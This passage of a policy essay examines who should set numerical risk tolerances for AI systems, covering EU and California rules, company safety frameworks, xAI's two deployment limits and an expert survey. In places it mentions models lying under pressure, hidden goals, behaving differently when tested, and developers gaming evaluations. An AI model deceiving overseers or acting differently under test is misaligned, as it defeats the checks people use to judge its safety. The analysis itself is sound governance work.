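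Even the procedure isn't binding yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of that delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of this change in June. The rules now take effect in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. By October 2026 the organisations had published one of the standards, on quality management.

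Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a company defines its own risk tiers, explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and includes a safety margin. The company again chooses the numbers, although it must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament timeline, only an actual harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

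California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This definition sets a severity threshold but no probability threshold. At the federal level, NIST's voluntary framework recommends that companies define their risk tolerances, but it doesn't give values either.

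Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to leave numbers out, unless the law requires them. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep its failure rate below 5%.

### What the companies have written down

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published a policy by December 2025.

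Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

The leading companies describe their limits in different ways:

| Company | How its 2025 framework draws the line | What it leaves open |
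|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tiers of model capability, each with required safeguards | How well safeguards against misuse must work at the highest tier |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | What probability of this it would accept |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |
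| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent | What counts as reducing a risk to "moderate" |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, plus limits on two tests | What probability of such harm it would accept |

None of the twelve combined a severity with a probability, so none had a risk tolerance in the full sense. Some set measurable triggers. OpenAI's trigger for AI that speeds up AI research, for instance, applies if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These triggers determine when a company should add safeguards, but they don't measure how much risk remains afterward.

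None of the companies' frameworks documents a process for setting a tolerance, and almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some freedom to judge their safeguards by comparison with what competitors do. If each company may relax its limits because another has, the industry's tolerance can rise without anyone choosing the new level.

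These scores measure what the companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues described earlier, and Campos is one of the assessors. A company that considers numerical tolerances premature would dispute these criteria. Some of the documents have also changed since they were scored. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is still built on capability thresholds, but it now includes a change log. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

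### xAI's two limits

xAI came closest to publishing a tolerance. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, still had "X%" where the thresholds should be, with 15% as an example for a virology test. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August, xAI (2025) filled in two numbers as conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from an internal test set. It also had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. (Stelling and colleagues write that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, but the first of these limits is one.)

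The framework doesn't give a sample size, a confidence level or the mix of queries, and without them the limits mean little. By the zero-failure formula, 59 restricted queries with no answers would show with 95% confidence that the first limit is met. Five honest replies in a row would be enough for the second. If xAI only compares the observed rate with the limit, a model that really answers 6% of restricted queries has a 28% chance of passing a test of 100 such queries.

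The choice of queries can matter even more. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives an answer rate of 0.00 on the company's own set of harmful requests, but 17% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The card has no result for the set of restricted queries that the limit refers to.

The limit is also loose for this kind of harm. If each attempt to get a restricted answer had an independent 1-in-20 chance of succeeding, someone would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 59.

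Critics' more basic objection to the limit on MASK is that it measures the wrong thing. xAI uses it as a test for loss of control, but a model can lie to please a user without having any goals of its own, and a model with hidden goals could answer honestly until it had a chance to act on them. The 50% limit is also more lenient than it sounds, because xAI counts a reply as dishonest only if the model explicitly contradicts a consistent belief, so evasions and refusals don't count as dishonest. xAI concedes that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

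Six days after publishing the limits, xAI put out the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company released the model anyway, reasoning that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. This may be a fair judgement of the risk, but the framework had made no exception for coding models, and according to the card, people can use this one for general chat.

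A later model, Grok 4 Fast, shows how much depends on the choice of lot. Users can switch off its reasoning to get faster replies, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Microsoft's product page for the model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning, which meets the 50% limit, and 63% without, which exceeds it. Even the 47% may not be enough to show that the true rate is below the limit. Its 95% upper bound would be just under 50% if the test had 1,000 questions, but about 53% if it had 200.

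xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December, and repeated its plan to add more. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains neither of them. The company now promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", with an appropriate safety margin, which are the terms of the European code. The new framework doesn't give the size of the margin or a reason for dropping the old limits. xAI still runs the honesty test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers it, and the company corrected the result five days after first publishing the card. But readers no longer have a limit to compare the result with.

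The old limits were too vague and too loose, but when the company exceeded one of them, anyone could see it within a week.

### What experts think

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how to treat uncertainty about both, and how much the cost of safeguards should count. These are value judgments, and a company's technical knowledge doesn't entitle it to make them for everyone else.

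For now, though, they advise companies to set provisional risk thresholds themselves, use these to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates are still unreliable, but testers can at least roughly measure what a model can do. A regulator could set a tolerance for the dose assistant today, because testers can count its failures.

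Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about this in the autumn of 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the averages show a clear dislike of leaving the decision to companies:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
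| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. The idea is easy to agree with because the statement doesn't specify who decides when panel members disagree.

The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) and AI companies (0.79) for verifying whether a system exceeds a threshold. They were still fairly comfortable with companies checking results, though they strongly opposed letting companies choose the limits alone. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

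The survey has some weaknesses. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and fewer than half took part. About 22% of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector. The researchers didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea. Respondents also showed little enthusiasm for making thresholds quantitative, since 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that they should be.

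### Who has a claim to choose?

**Developers** know most about how their systems fail, can update a limit in days when a new problem appears, and have a reputation to protect. But they receive the income from a release while other people suffer much of the harm. Under Deming's rule for inspecting parts, a developer that pays only a tenth of the cost of a failure will calculate a break-even failure rate ten times too high, even if it does the calculation honestly.

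**Regulators** can claim a mandate from elected legislators and can force companies to comply. They are also the only candidates who can set one harm budget for all similar products. But they are often slow, and they may come to depend on the companies for expertise. Officials also get blamed when a product they approved kills someone, but rarely when people die waiting for a product they delayed, which gives them a reason to set tolerances too strictly. In the hospital example from the previous section, each day of delay allowed nine avoidable dose errors that no newspaper would report.

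Standards bodies are good at defining measurements that competitors can all use, and a European standard covers many countries at once. They have a weaker claim to decide how much harm people should accept. Experts whose employers pay for their time can attend committee meetings more easily than patients can. Even reading the drafts costs money. The German edition of the draft on risk management, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November and cost at least €173.40. The committee was probably right not to choose the acceptable level of risk itself, but that means someone else has to.

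In the valve trade, the choice is left to **customers**. A factory and its supplier agree on an acceptance quality limit, and if they choose badly, one of them bears the loss. This works well for AI when the customer suffers the failures and can switch to another developer. An oil company that buys software to estimate free deck space is in this position. A hospital that buys a dose assistant is only partly in this position, because the patients who would receive the wrong doses never see the contract. A small clinic may also have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

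**Insurers** have a financial reason to estimate the failure rate accurately. Suppose the dose assistant answers a million questions a day, makes a serious error on one in 100 million, and each error leads to a $2 million claim. Expected claims are about $7.3 million a year. If the true error rate is ten times higher, they are about $73 million, so an insurer has good reason to demand a proper test before offering a price. But a rich developer can pay the premium and keep operating despite the harm. Insurers also cap their payouts, so with a $100 million cap, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one.

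**Courts** decide after someone has been harmed. In a 1947 American case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A judge could apply the same test to a developer that skipped a $1 million evaluation which would have removed a 1-in-100 chance of $500 million in damage. The expected damage was $5 million, so the developer should have paid for the evaluation. The threat of such judgments may make developers more careful, but it works poorly when victims can't prove that an AI system caused their injury, and a judgment comes too late for a catastrophe.

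The people who bear the risk have the best moral claim to a say, particularly if they didn't choose to take it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured input from those most affected (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66). Some warned that both groups may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a stronger argument against asking them for a failure probability than against consulting them at all. Few patients could say whether 10⁻⁸ per question is acceptable, but many could discuss how many serious dose errors a year a national service should allow, and what they would give up to have fewer. Specialists can then turn their answers into a tolerance. Affected people will also disagree. Patients with kidney disease may want a strict limit, while people who live far from a pharmacy may want the assistant soon.

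Regulators have the best overall claim to set the limits for serious harm to people outside the contract, provided that they consult those people about the harm budget and publish their reasons. If a failure would affect only the customer, a contract is enough to set the limits. Insurers and courts can then press developers to stay within them.

### Dividing the work

Choosing the tolerance is only one of four tasks. Someone also has to define the lot, run the test, and decide what happens after a failure. The industrial standard ISO 2859-1 lets a single responsible authority hold most of these powers, and that authority can be the producer's own quality department. Each task gives a developer a different opportunity to favour its own product, so moving one of them elsewhere removes only part of the problem:

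| Task | What a developer could do | Who could do it instead | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tolerance | Pick a rate that its model already meets | A regulator, or the buyer in a contract | Officials fear accidents more than delays |
| Defining the lot | Leave out the uses or settings that fail | The regulator, using a list from the developer | The developer still writes the list |
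| Running the test | Retry until it passes, or train on the questions | An accredited tester | The tester wants to be hired again |
| Deciding after a failure | Explain the failure away | The regulator or buyer | The regulator may not want to admit a mistake |

Under Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate, the developer no longer does the first task but still does the third, so it could run the test several times and report the best attempt.

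A fixed tolerance isn't enough if the developer still controls the lot. With Grok 4 Fast, for example, a company that wanted to meet the 50% limit could count only the setting with reasoning, or it could pool the two settings. If a share x of questions goes to the model without reasoning, the pooled dishonesty rate is 47% + 16% · x, which is below 50% when x is below about 19%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every setting that users can select to pass separately. The developer would still have to supply the list of settings, so the regulator would need to penalize leaving one out.

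An outside tester prevents the developer from hiding failed attempts, and can keep the questions secret so that nobody trains the model on them. But if the developer chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. In a zero-failure test of 299 questions, marking one doubtful answer correct may be enough to turn a fail into a pass. The regulator could instead assign testers from an accredited list and pay them from a common fund to which all developers contribute, so that a tester's income doesn't depend on whether the product passes.

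After a failure, someone has to decide whether to withdraw the system, restrict it, fix it or accept the result. xAI made this decision itself for Grok Code Fast 1. It argued afterwards that a coding model didn't need to meet the limit, which in effect changed which models the limit covered. Most companies' frameworks don't make clear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

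Taking this last task away from developers completely would be a mistake, because they can switch off a dangerous system within minutes and a regulator can't. A better rule would let either side stop the system but require the regulator's agreement to restart it. The developer could then act quickly in an emergency but couldn't declare its own failure harmless and carry on. The regulator might still be too slow to approve a restart, or reluctant to admit that it should never have approved the system. Appeals to a separate body, with a deadline for its decision, would help with both problems.

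Separating the four tasks takes time and money that a small developer may not have, and it isn't always necessary. The oil company that estimates its own deck space can do all four itself, because it bears the losses from its own mistakes. For the dose assistant, the regulator should at least choose the tolerance and decide on restarts, since the patients who would be harmed can't do either.
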